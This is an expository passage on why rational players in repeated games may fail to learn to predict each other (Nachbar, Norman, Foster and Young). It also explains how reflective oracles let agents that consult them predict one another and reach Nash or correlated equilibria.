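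## Why do broad priors leave out the opponent's strategy?

The grim triggers made a workable prior because every best response to a mixture of grim triggers plays like another grim trigger. Few broader classes of strategies have this property. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that in many games, if players can learn from a prior and it doesn't favour particular strategies, it must leave out the players' own best responses. This strengthens a theorem Nachbar proved in the 1990s.

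### Two players who each expect a coin

Nachbar begins with the kind of prior that kept the two players in the last example from ever meeting, in which each is certain that the other flips a coin of unknown bias. Suppose they play matching pennies instead, and each starts as if it had already seen 1.5 heads and 1 tail. The matcher shows the side it thinks more likely, and the mismatcher shows the side it thinks less likely. Play then goes as follows:

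| Rounds | Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | mismatcher |
| 2–3 | tails | tails | matcher |
| 4–6 | tails | heads | mismatcher |
| 7–10 | heads | heads | matcher |
| 11–15 | heads | tails | mismatcher |

Each stretch lasts one round longer than the one before and ends when the losing player has seen enough to switch sides. The players therefore repeat the same cycle as Holmes and Moriarty, more and more slowly.

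After a long run of heads from the opponent, the matcher should show heads almost every time, and after a long run of tails it should show tails. A coin with a fixed bias can't do both, so no coin is a best response to this prior, and neither player behaves like one. Nachbar compares the situation to one in which each player is certain that it is the more sophisticated.

### Three conditions on what players consider possible

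Nachbar states the theorem for two sets of strategies, one for each player. Each player's set contains the strategies that the other player considers possible.

The sets are *learnable* if each player would learn to predict the other, whichever strategies in the sets they used. A player learns to predict the other if their forecasts of the next move become as accurate as one likes, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. If the opponent randomises, an accurate forecast gives the right probabilities. Any countable set is learnable, because a prior can give positive weight to each strategy in it. Some uncountable sets are learnable too, such as the set of coins of every possible bias. The set of all strategies is not learnable, because for every forecasting rule it contains a strategy that the rule fails to learn to predict.

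The sets are *consistent* if, for every ε above zero, each player's set contains a strategy that is an ε-best response to that player's own beliefs and remains one after every history the player considers possible. Without the requirement about histories, a strategy could count as nearly best while prescribing bad actions in the distant future or after unlikely events.

*Caution and symmetry* prevents the sets from being tailored to one particular equilibrium. It has two parts:

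- For every strategy in a player's set, the set contains a deterministic version. This version only makes moves that the original makes with a probability above some fixed ξ. An example is the strategy that always makes the original's most likely move.
- Take any deterministic strategy in one player's set, and any rule that translates that player's moves into the other's. The other player's set contains a deterministic strategy that makes the translated moves in nearly every round when the two strategies meet.

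A translated strategy is no harder to think of than the original, since it is the same program with different labels on its output. In the earlier paper, Nachbar argues that a player who ruled it out would be thick-headed. Such a player might keep making wrong forecasts and never notice that the opponent was using a trivial variant of a strategy the player could have learned.

The usual ways of limiting complexity satisfy caution and symmetry, such as allowing only strategies that remember at most the last k rounds, or only those that a program can follow, with or without coin flips. The small set {always heads, always tails} also satisfies both conditions. A set that contains only "flip a fair coin" doesn't, because it has no deterministic version of that strategy. The set of grim triggers also fails, because one of the translations requires a strategy that answers repeated defection with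 cooperation, and no grim trigger does this.

### The evil twin

A strategy t is an *evil twin* of s if s is not a nearly best response to any belief that would let a player using s learn to predict t. A player that can predict the evil twin has a reason to abandon s.

This requires more than s doing badly against t. For example, unconditional cooperation is not an evil twin of the grim trigger strategy that never defects first. A patient player can predict every cooperative move and still believe that grim trigger is its best strategy, because it expects the other player to punish a defection.

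In matching pennies, every deterministic strategy for the matcher has an evil twin, an opposing strategy that always shows the opposite side. A matcher who learned to predict this opponent would expect to lose round after round, even though flipping a fair coin would win half the time. In a game where both players win when their coins differ, a deterministic strategy is its own evil twin, because two copies of it always show the same side.

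The proof uses evil twins as follows:

1. Suppose that the sets are learnable and consistent and satisfy caution and symmetry. By consistency, player 1's set contains an ε-best response, for an ε as small as we like.
2. The set also contains a deterministic version s of this strategy. The original makes each move of s with a probability above ξ, so one such move can cost at most ε/ξ, or the original would lose more than ε on average. Adding up the discounted costs, s falls short of a best response by at most ε/((1 − γ)ξ).
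3. By caution and symmetry, player 2's set contains a strategy t that nearly always answers the moves of s with whatever is worst for player 1.
4. By learnability, if the players used s and t, player 1 would at some point predict a long stretch of play almost perfectly.
5. Player 1 would then expect a low payoff from s throughout that stretch, and a higher one from some other strategy. The difference doesn't depend on ε, so for a small enough ε it exceeds the limit in step 2, which is a contradiction.

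In matching pennies, the difference in step 5 is nearly 1/2. With γ = 0.9 and ξ just under 1/2, the limit in step 2 is about 20ε, so the contradiction arises for any ε below about 1/40. The argument works even if player 2 never uses the evil twin, as long as player 1 would learn to predict it if player 2 used it.

### Which games the theorem covers

Step 5 needs a game in which the evil twin lowers the player's payoff enough. Let M be the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a deterministic move. Let m be the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold a player who knows the probabilities of the opponent's moves and plays a best response. The proof works for any γ below 1 if M is less than m for both players.

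| Game | M | m |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both win if the coins agree | 0 | 1/2 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 |

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. If they go to the same place, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different places, both get 0. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

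Patience complicates the argument in chicken. A driver who always swerves, and who learns that the other always swerves too, could get 4 instead of 3 by going straight. But a patient driver may settle for 3 if he believes the other would respond by going straight from then on. This doesn't deter an impatient driver, so Nachbar has a second version of the theorem for players who are impatient enough. It covers every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is always at least as good as every other. In chicken, the proof works for γ below 1/5. Nachbar didn't know whether patient players could meet all the conditions in these games, and had no example in which they do.

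Neither version applies to the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, defecting is always at least as good as cooperating, so defecting forever is a best response for an impatient player, whatever it believes. Any set of strategies that includes defecting forever therefore contains a best response for that player.

### Why adding hypotheses doesn't help

In an example from the earlier paper, both players in matching pennies consider only three strategies possible: a fair coin, always heads and always tails. Each player gives all three positive probability, so they would learn to predict an opponent who used any of them. But none of the three is a best response to these beliefs, because a player who learns that the opponent always shows heads should then choose whichever side wins against heads.

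Suppose both players show heads in the first round. The matcher now thinks heads more likely and shows it again, while the mismatcher switches to tails. The matcher has then seen one head and one tail, which rules out both constant strategies, so it is certain it faces a fair coin. It sees no advantage in switching to tails, so it can keep showing heads forever while the mismatcher shows tails and wins every round. Whatever the players show first, one of them can end up in this position.

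If both players flipped fair coins, they would be in equilibrium. But a fair coin is a best response only for a player who gives the constant strategies no weight. Even a weight of one in a billion is too much, because after 40 heads in a row the player would be about 99.9% sure that the opponent always shows heads. For the coin to be optimal, the players would have to start with equilibrium beliefs, but learning was supposed to explain how they reach those beliefs.

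A larger set of strategies has the same problem. If the opponent remembers at most k rounds, a player needs to remember more than k rounds to exploit what it learns. If the opponent's set contains every deterministic strategy that a program can follow, and the prior gives all of them weight, none of these strategies is a nearly best response to that prior. A program could find a nearly best response to any belief it could compute, but no program can compute this prior, because no program can list exactly these strategies.

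A player that is a program must therefore leave out some computable strategies from its prior. It could learn to play an equilibrium if it happened to leave out the right ones. Nachbar finds it ironic that a theory of rational learning might work only for players of limited rationality, and he sees no reason why their limits should exclude the right strategies.

Requiring players to treat their opponents as being as sophisticated as themselves doesn't help either. Under this principle, a player who finds a strategy optimal should be able to learn to predict an opponent who uses an analogous one. Nachbar shows that this can be impossible. In the game where both players win if their coins differ, every deterministic strategy is its own evil twin, so none is a best response to beliefs under which the player could learn to predict a copy of itself. But every belief has a deterministic best response,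 so no belief satisfies the principle, and some naivety about the opponent is unavoidable.

The definition of caution can be questioned because it leaves out payoffs, which a sensible player might use to decide which strategies are worth considering. Nachbar accepts this but calls the definition a natural benchmark in the absence of a better theory of how players form beliefs.

### Must players be able to predict an irrational twin?

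Norman uses payoffs to weaken the learnability condition. In a game where both players win if their coins match, the evil twin of "always heads" is "always tails". If the two meet, both players get nothing forever, so the evil twin also hurts the player who uses it. Two players who both predicted accurately and played best responses would never behave like this, so Norman sees no reason to require that they could learn to predict such behavior.

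Under Norman's weaker condition, each player's set of strategies must still contain a nearly best response to that player's beliefs, but the players only have to learn to predict the play that these responses produce. Norman proves that play then eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The impossibility proof then needs a twin that harms the other player while doing well for itself, which Norman calls an "evil genius". The mismatcher's twin in matching pennies is one, because it wins every round. We can find the games with this problem by replacing M with M*, the most that a player can get from a deterministic move if the opponent plays its own best response (the one worst for the player, if there are several). In matching pennies M* is 0, still below the m of 1/2, and M* is also below m in rock, paper, scissors. If both players win when the coins agree, the best response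 to heads is heads, so M* is 1. In the battle of the sexes it is 2. Norman's version of the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to these last two games, or to many other coordination games. Even where M* is below m, the theorem applies only to players who are impatient enough. But if all nearly best responses give every action a positive probability after every history, Nachbar's original argument still holds, however patient the players are.

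To show that learning can succeed, Norman considers coordination games in which the players have to choose the same action. Each player has a uniform prior over all strategies that remember at most κ rounds. For a large enough κ, this set contains nearly best responses that lead the players to coordinate eventually. The players mix in some random moves until their actions happen to match, and then they keep matching. Each player randomizes only to the extent that it expects this to lower its payoff only slightly. The players have to know a limit on memory, because otherwise an opponent might start to behave in an entirely new way at any time.

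The two players who never met were also in a coordination game, and they failed to meet because they played exact best responses without any randomness. Norman proves that some nearly best responses avoid this, but not that players would choose them. In another of Norman's examples, which comes from the economist Alvaro Sandroni, each player starts out believing that the other strictly reciprocates. Each then finds it best to cooperate forever and becomes confident that the other will too. That prior already predicts how the players will behave, so it arguably assumes part of the coordination that learning was meant to explain.

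### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Norman's argument leaves matching pennies as the hard case. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a stronger negative result about games like it. They make no assumptions about the players' priors but assume that neither player knows exactly what the other wants.

In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for small prizes. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player has fixed tastes that the other doesn't know. For now, suppose both care only about the current day.

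After ten days, B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. Write u for B's utility. B is willing to flip a coin only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected utility:

0.127 · u(buying a cone) + 0.873 · u(eating chips) = 0.127 · u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 · u(buying a shake)

Suppose nature drew these four utilities at random from a continuous range before the first day. Once three of them are fixed, only one value of the fourth satisfies the equation, and a continuous draw has probability zero of hitting it. B's forecast doesn't depend on B's utilities, because it predicts what A will do and A doesn't know them. It depends only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten days there are about a million possible histories, and so at most a million possible forecasts. Each makes B indifferent with probability zero, so the probability that any of them does is also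 zero. The same argument applies to any other day.

Rational players will therefore almost never choose a side at random in this game. If both forecasts were accurate, each player would be nearly certain which side the other was about to show. But for any pair of sides, at least one player would do better by switching, so at least one forecast must be badly wrong. If the prizes are worth roughly the same, the loser of each round always forecast badly, because it would have won if it had given the other's actual move a probability clearly above 1/2.

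Foster and Young credit this argument to the economist James Jordan, who used it in 1993 to show that short-sighted players can't learn equilibria in which they have to randomise.

### The theorem for forward-looking players

Patient players can also test each other, or use threats and rewards that involve no randomness and that the other player might learn to predict. Foster and Young prove that even patient players can still fail to learn to predict each other.

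The model starts from a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that every equilibrium of this game gives every action a positive probability. Matching pennies is an example, up to a constant added to the payoffs. Before the first round, nature adds an independent random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous distribution on a narrow interval around zero. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever, see all moves, and play exact best responses to their forecasts. Their discount factors can be any numbers below 1.

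If the interval is narrow enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. "Learning to predict" here means that the average squared error of the forecasts approaches zero, so occasional mistakes are allowed. Play also does not come close to an equilibrium. The abstract of the published version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), describes the forecasts as substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

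For matching pennies, with payoffs of about 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that both players have some chance of learning to predict each other. Then at some point they are very likely to forecast accurately for the next n rounds, for any n we choose.
2. Each player can get about 1/2 per round by flipping a fair coin, and their actual payoffs add up to about 1. As their forecasts are nearly right, each must expect about 1/2.
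3. If one player were nearly certain to show a particular side, the other would foresee it. It could win that round and then flip fair coins, for an expected payoff clearly above 1/2. So neither player's next move can be nearly certain, and both must randomise in each of the n rounds.
4. A player who is willing to randomise in all n rounds must be indifferent between showing heads throughout and showing tails throughout.
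5. Now raise both of that player's payoffs from heads by the same amount. If n is large, this makes heads throughout more attractive, so at most one such amount leaves the player exactly indifferent. A continuous draw hits that amount with probability zero.
6. There are only countably many histories after which this could happen, so the total probability is zero.

This proof uses only the forecasts that a prior gives after each history, and it puts no restrictions on those forecasts. The theorem therefore covers every prior, as well as non-Bayesian rules for learning from past moves. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, players whose priors contain a grain of truth learn to predict each other. So in these games, for almost every draw, at least one player's prior lacks a grain of truth, however carefully someone designs the priors. A designer who knew the payoffs could give the players equilibrium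 beliefs, but the players don't have this information.

Similar failures can occur in any finite game if the random amounts follow a normal distribution. Because that distribution has no upper or lower limit, there is a positive probability that the draw turns the game into one in which prediction fails.

### Accurate averages and wrong forecasts

An outside observer may still see something that looks like an equilibrium. In the matching pennies game between two players who each expect the other to flip a coin, each of the four combinations of sides comes up about a quarter of the time in the long run, as it would if both flipped fair coins. But neither player ever flips a coin. Each is certain to show one particular side in every round, so both forecasts are always off by nearly 1/2. After 1,000 rounds, each player gives heads a probability within 0.03 of 1/2, yet the same combination comes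 up for about 45 rounds in a row. Anyone who looked at the order of the moves would notice this, but the players miss it because they consider only coins possible.

This way of playing, in which each player responds to how often the other has made each move, is called fictitious play. It doesn't always produce the same averages as equilibrium play. The two players who never met also showed heads half the time, but if they had played the equilibrium by flipping fair coins, they would have matched in half the rounds. In some games with three or more actions, even the frequencies of individual actions never settle down.

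Forecasts can also be right on average across opponents. Suppose that half of the opponents who could have produced the moves so far would show heads next, and the other half tails. The best possible forecast is then 50%, even though the actual opponent is certain to show a particular side. Jordan proved that forecasts of this kind approach the equilibria of the game if the players' beliefs start in equilibrium. Foster and Young point out that these forecasts are still far off for almost every individual opponent.

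Nachbar acknowledges that the usual definition of learning can be too strict when an opponent's payoffs are private, so he only requires players to learn the rule by which those payoffs determine the opponent's strategy. A version of his impossibility theorem still holds for this kind of learning, unless one assumes that the players use equilibrium rules from the start.

### What each theorem assumes

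| | Nachbar | Foster and Young |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs** | may be known to everyone | private, with a continuous random part |
| **Beliefs** | learnable, with caution and symmetry | any forecasts based on past moves |
| **Players' choices** | nearly best responses | exact best responses |
| **Games** | many, including coordination games | close to zero-sum, with equilibria that use every action |
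| **Conclusion** | the sets contain no nearly best response for at least one player | at least one player almost surely never learns to predict |

Nachbar's conclusion is weaker than Foster and Young's in one respect. Under Nachbar's result, if a player's best response lies outside the set the other player considers possible, the other player may or may not predict it. Foster and Young prove that prediction fails with probability 1.

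But their result depends more heavily on exact rationality. A player who is willing to lose a tiny amount can flip a coin whenever two actions are nearly equal in value, and the argument from indifference no longer applies. Norman cites a 2015 result by the economist Yuichi Noguchi showing that players with suitable priors who only nearly maximise approach an approximate equilibrium in randomly perturbed games. Nachbar's theorem already allows for nearly best responses, so relaxing exact maximisation in this way doesn't avoid it. Avoiding it requires giving up some of the caution and symmetry in the players' beliefs.

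Two players in matching pennies who are each certain that the other flips a fair coin fail the assumptions of both theorems. Their sets contain no deterministic strategies, and they know the payoffs exactly, so they can be exactly indifferent. For similar reasons, the theorems don't apply to the much larger class that Wyeth and colleagues build with a reflective oracle. Some of the randomising strategies in that class have no deterministic version in it, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

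## How can an oracle answer questions about agents that consult it?

An oracle that always gives definite answers can't be right about every program that consults it, because a program can query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the oracle answer at random in borderline cases. Their reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including those that consult the same oracle. Two agents with access to it can therefore predict each other without simulating each other.

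### The definition

As before, the programs are Turing machines with random bits, but they can now also call the oracle. Each machine takes an input, such as a history, and outputs 0 or 1. A query is a question of the form "Does machine T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?", where the threshold p is a rational number between 0 and 1.

The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p, and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or pick one at random, with any odds. It draws a fresh answer on each call, even when a machine repeats a query. An oracle O is therefore completely described by the probability O(T, x, p) that it answers yes to each query.

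Wyeth and colleagues state the definition in terms of a value q. An oracle O is reflective if, for every machine T and input x, there is a number q such that

P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0)

O(T, x, p) = 1 whenever p < q

O(T, x, p) = 0 whenever p > q

Here P is the probability when T runs with access to O itself. The right answers depend on what the machines do, which depends on the answers they get. If T is certain to output either 0 or 1, the two bounds on q are equal, and q is the probability that T outputs 1.

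An agent can find q by repeated halving, as with a halting oracle, starting with the threshold 1/2. Ten queries narrow q down to a range about 0.001 wide. If a threshold equals q, the oracle may answer that query randomly, but the search still converges to q. For example, if q is 1/2 and the first answer is yes, the search moves to the range from 1/2 to 1. Every later answer is no, so the range shrinks toward 1/2.

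The agent never runs T, so there is no regress. But it cannot reliably tell whether q is exactly 1/2 or slightly more.

### The liar machine

Let L be a machine that asks whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If a is the probability of a yes, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. There are three cases:

- If 1 − a is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer yes for certain. Then a is 1 and L never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
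- If 1 − a is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer no for certain. Then a is 0 and L always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
- If 1 − a is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer as it likes, and a = 1/2 is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. L still does the opposite of each answer, but the query is about L's probability of outputting 1, and neither yes nor no is wrong when that probability is exactly 1/2.

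The probability with which the oracle must answer yes depends on the liar. If L asks about the threshold 0.3 instead, it has to output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7. Another liar might ask about the threshold 1/2 twice, and output 0 only if both answers are yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability a each time, this liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − a². That must equal 1/2, so a must be about 0.707.

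### Machines that never halt

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Then q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs so that their probabilities, q for 1 and 1 − q for 0, add up to 1. If q is 0.3, output 0 gets all of the missing probability, and if q is 0.5, output 1 does.

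For games with more than two actions, Wyeth and colleagues give each possible output its own q and require these values to sum to 1. The earlier *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a looser definition that covers only two outputs. In the example, this definition lets the oracle answer at random for every threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, so the search for q can end at different points on different runs. The average of these points serves as the completed probability.

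Solomonoff's prior has to include programs that may never produce an output. Completion handles these too, because the oracle assigns a proper probability distribution to every machine's output. An agent can find the probabilities by binary search.

A reflective oracle need not be a halting oracle. Suppose a machine runs program n and outputs 1 if the program ever halts. If the program halts, the oracle must assign probability 1 to that output. It may also assign probability 1 if the program never halts, so its answers need not distinguish the two cases. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Some oracles do contain the information, though. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle can assign any output probabilities to a machine that never halts, so one could choose an oracle whose probabilities for such machines encode which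 programs halt.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

It is easy to find a consistent answer for one liar. But infinitely many machines can ask about themselves and each other, and all the answers have to fit together. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by starting with two tables of guesses. One gives the probability of a yes for every query. The other gives, for every machine at every stage of its calculation, a provisional probability that it will output 1. The following rules then say what a revised pair of tables may contain:

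1. If a machine's provisional probability is above p, the revised probability of a yes at threshold p is 1. If it is below p, the revised probability is 0. If it equals p, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
2. If a machine's next step is to halt, its revised probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output.
3. If its next step is an ordinary one, it takes over the provisional probability of the state it moves to. If it tosses a coin, it gets the weighted average for the two states that could follow.
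4. If it calls the oracle, it also gets a weighted average, with the weights taken from the first table.

A pair of tables that counts as a permitted revision of itself describes a reflective oracle, and its second table contains the values of q. This is because, for any number of steps, a machine's entry in the second table is at least the probability that the machine outputs 1 within that many steps, and at most the probability that it doesn't output 0 within them. As the number of steps grows, these two probabilities converge to the two bounds in the definition.

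Such a pair exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. The theorem requires that every pair of tables has at least one permitted revision, and that averages and limits of permitted revisions are also permitted.

These requirements explain why the oracle must be able to randomise. The answer must be yes just above the threshold and no just below it, so the condition on limits makes both answers permissible at the threshold itself. The condition on averages then makes every probability in between permissible too. If the oracle could give only definite answers, the condition on averages would fail, and the oracle could not give the only consistent answer to the liar.

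### Players who consult the oracle

John Nash used the same theorem of Kakutani's to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, and the two results are closely connected. Take an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and payoffs between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E that works out what would happen after each action and outputs 1 with probability

(payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2

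If the payoffs are uncertain, E's overall probability of outputting 1 is the average of this expression. It is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent therefore only needs to ask the oracle once whether E outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if not. When the oracle answers at random, the two actions are equally good, so the agent loses nothing. An agent with more actions can compare the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

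E runs a program for the whole world, which contains the other agents as ordinary parts. Each of these agents calls the oracle once and acts on the answer, which avoids the regress that would arise if they ran machines like E.

In matching pennies, let m be the probability that the matcher shows heads and n the probability that the mismatcher does. For the matcher, heads has expected payoff n and tails 1 − n, so its machine E outputs "heads is better" with probability n. By the same calculation, the mismatcher's machine gives that output with probability 1 − m. By the earlier argument for the game's equilibrium, the oracle's answers are consistent only if m and n are both 1/2, so both players choose at random even though neither program contains a coin toss. The programs that stopped their simulations at random only came close to these probabilities.

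Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every game with finitely many players who each make one choice, the players' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their queries meet the conditions for reflectiveness.

Every equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle, at least when the payoffs are rational numbers. We can construct one by fixing the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities, then using the fixed-point argument to fill in the other answers. Those other answers can't affect the equilibrium because the players' machines consult the oracle only about one another.

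These agents defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. E compares the two actions while holding the other player's behaviour fixed, as causal decision theory prescribes, so defecting always yields a higher payoff. The FairBots could cooperate because each one's action depended on what it could prove about the other's. Reflective oracles let these agents predict each other, but the agents cooperate no more than ordinary game theory predicts.

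One can also turn queries into a game, as Fallenstein and colleagues do for a finite set of queries whose machines consult the oracle only about queries in the set, and only a limited number of times. They create one player for each query, whose probability of playing 1 stands for the probability of a yes. The player's payoff is the machine's output probability if it plays 1 and the threshold p if it plays 0, so it does best to play 1 exactly when the right answer is yes.

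A machine that repeats a query, such as the liar that asks twice, needs independent answers, but a player makes only one move. The game therefore includes copies of each player, and further players who punish a copy for using different odds from the original. Three queries with at most two calls each give a game with 15 players. Any method of finding Nash equilibria will then find consistent answers for the set.

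### The choice of oracle settles the equilibrium

Many games have several equilibria, and the players can't choose between them by asking the oracle, since its answers are already based on one of them. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (jessicata, 2018) gives a simple example. Two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets a known amount, here 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

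A player does best to choose Y if the other chooses it with a probability above 1/3, and X if that probability is below 1/3. This leaves three possibilities:

| Oracle's answer to "is Y better?" | What the players do | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| always yes | both choose Y | 2 |
| always no | both choose X | 1 |
| yes with probability 1/3 | each chooses Y a third of the time | 2/3 |

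All three are consistent, so there is a reflective oracle for each. The players run the same programs in every row, yet they get three times as much in the first as in the last. The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour the first row. The players also have to consult the same oracle, because if one player's oracle always answers yes and the other's always answers no, both get nothing.

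The same thing can happen with a single machine. The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* considers a machine that queries the oracle on whether it will itself output 1 with probability at least 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Unlike the liar, this machine has several consistent solutions, since the oracle's answer can be correct when the machine's probability of outputting 1 is 0, 1/2 or 1.

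Averaging two reflective oracles doesn't always give another one. If we average the oracles in the first two rows of the table, each player chooses Y with probability 1/2, independently of the other. But a player who expects this should always choose Y. The post notes the related difficulty that no rule for choosing an oracle can vary smoothly with the numbers in the programs.

jessicata shows what a similar restriction costs in the coordination game. Let the payoff from both choosing Y vary from 0 to 2, and suppose that each player's probability of choosing Y changes continuously with it. Either a player chooses badly at one of the extremes, or at some payoff in between it chooses Y exactly half the time. In the second case the players match only half the time if they randomise independently. No such pair of strategies can guarantee to come within 1/2 of the best possible payoff.

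Sharing a random number solves the problem. Suppose each player observes the payoff with an error of at most ε, and both then see the same random number. jessicata gives them a rule that keeps their expected loss to at most 2√ε + ε, or about 0.02 if ε is 0.0001. They usually switch from X to Y together because they compare nearly the same observation with the same random number.

The correlated version of the oracle provides this kind of shared randomness by drawing all its answers from one joint distribution. Each answer has to be right given what it reveals about the other answers. For example, the oracle could tell both players to choose X half the time and both to choose Y the other half. Such oracles correspond to correlated equilibria, in which the players follow private advice from a common source and none of them gains by ignoring it. The average of two such oracles is always another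 such oracle. This version requires restricting the machines so that no query depends on the oracle's answer to that same query, which rules out the liar.

Another approach is to rule out fragile equilibria. *mirix stanford report*, an account of a May 2015 workshop, suggests adding a little noise to the oracle's answers and keeping only the oracles that remain consistent as the noise shrinks to zero. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose Y, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing X is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. But if the other player might choose Y by mistake, Y is strictly better, so this test removes the equilibrium. The test doesn't remove any of the three equilibria in the table, and the choice between those remains arbitrary.

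### Approaching the oracle in the limit

The fixed-point theorem proves that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't show how to find one, and no program can compute one. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of a yes for any query to within 1/3. Then a machine could run this program on the query about its own output, at threshold 1/2, and do the opposite of the more likely answer. This machine always halts and doesn't consult the oracle, so its output is fixed in advance. The probability of a yes must therefore be 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. The machine then does the opposite of the correct answer, which is a contradiction. The earlier liar avoids this because it gets only a random yes or no, not the probability of a yes.

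Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit-computable. Their program puts all queries in a list and builds up a table of answers:

1. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries. Each entry is a probability, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
2. To test the table, the program runs the machines in these queries for k steps each. It cuts off any machine that needs more time or asks about a query further down the list, so it can only underestimate their output probabilities.
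3. If an estimate already contradicts one of the answers, the program rejects the table.
4. Otherwise it adds the next query and adjusts the earlier entries by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
5. If no extension passes the test, it goes back a stage and tries another table.

The program never gets permanently stuck, because rounding the answers of a reflective oracle gives a table that passes at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program can return to it only finitely many times, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to their stricter definition and to any finite number of outputs.

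A reflective oracle is limit-computable, as are Solomonoff's predictions. This is a weak guarantee, because nobody can tell how close the program's current table is to the final answers. A table may pass every test for a million stages and then fail, and the program may have to revise even its first answer.

The search is also enormous. Stage 10 has about 10³⁰ possible tables, even though ten queries hardly cover anything of interest. There are also many reflective oracles, and the order in which the program tries tables affects which one it approaches. In the coordination game, that order could determine whether the players get 2, 1 or 2/3.

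### A predictor inside its own class

A reflective oracle allows a broad class of programs to contain both its ideal predictor and a program that looks up each of that predictor's forecasts and writes the less likely symbol, which is impossible with ordinary programs.

Suppose a predictor F gives weight 1/2 to a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.8, and weight 1/2 to a contrarian C. C asks the oracle whether F gives 1 a probability greater than 1/2, and writes 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If C writes 1 with probability c, F's forecast is 0.4 + c/2. The only consistent value of c is 0.2, which makes the forecast exactly 1/2. F then gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so C has no less likely symbol to write.

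If C's weight is only 0.1, F's forecast is at least 0.72 whatever C does, so C certainly writes 0 and F predicts badly. When F sees the 0, it raises C's weight to about 0.36. After a few such surprises, the weight is high enough that the forecast is exactly 1/2. As the weight approaches 1, c also approaches 1/2, so F's forecasts of C become accurate.

Wyeth and colleagues construct such a predictor for the whole reflective class, which consists of the completed distributions of all machines with access to a given reflective oracle. The predictor belongs to the class and dominates every member. Kusum proves a further closure property: any distribution that a program can calculate from the forecasts of a member is itself a member. For example, a program might take the predictor's forecasts and replace any above 0.9 with 0.9. The result is still in the class, so the predictor dominates it too.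 If the change takes k bits to describe, the new forecasts can reduce the total logarithmic loss by at most (k + C) ln 2, where C is now a constant that doesn't depend on the change. (Kusum also uses this to show that the predictor learns rules that cover only part of what it sees.)

The reverse question is whether one can calculate every member of the class from the predictor's forecasts without the oracle. Dominance doesn't guarantee this. For any predictor that gives every finite string a positive probability, Kusum constructs another distribution that stays within a factor of two of it but that no program can calculate from the predictor's forecasts. The new distribution changes the forecasts only after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Any sequence passes through at most one of these, so the change has little effect on the probability of any string. Because there are infinitely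 many such histories, the changes can encode an incomputable sequence, one bit at each history. This distribution may lie outside the reflective class, so it doesn't settle the question for members of the class.

Kusum then uses the same histories to build a predictor whose forecasts do suffice. Number all the pairs that consist of a machine in the class and a history. If the machine in the nth pair gives 1 a probability of p after its history, the new predictor's forecast after the nth special history is

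1/3 + p/3

The new predictor makes the same forecasts as the original everywhere else. Multiplying a stored forecast by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers p, so a stored forecast of 0.6 means that p is 0.8. The stored forecasts lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and each sequence meets at most one of them. The new predictor therefore gives every string at least a third of the probability that the original gives it, and still dominates the class. The stored forecasts add at most ln 3, or about 1.1, to the predictor's logarithmic loss over an entire sequence.

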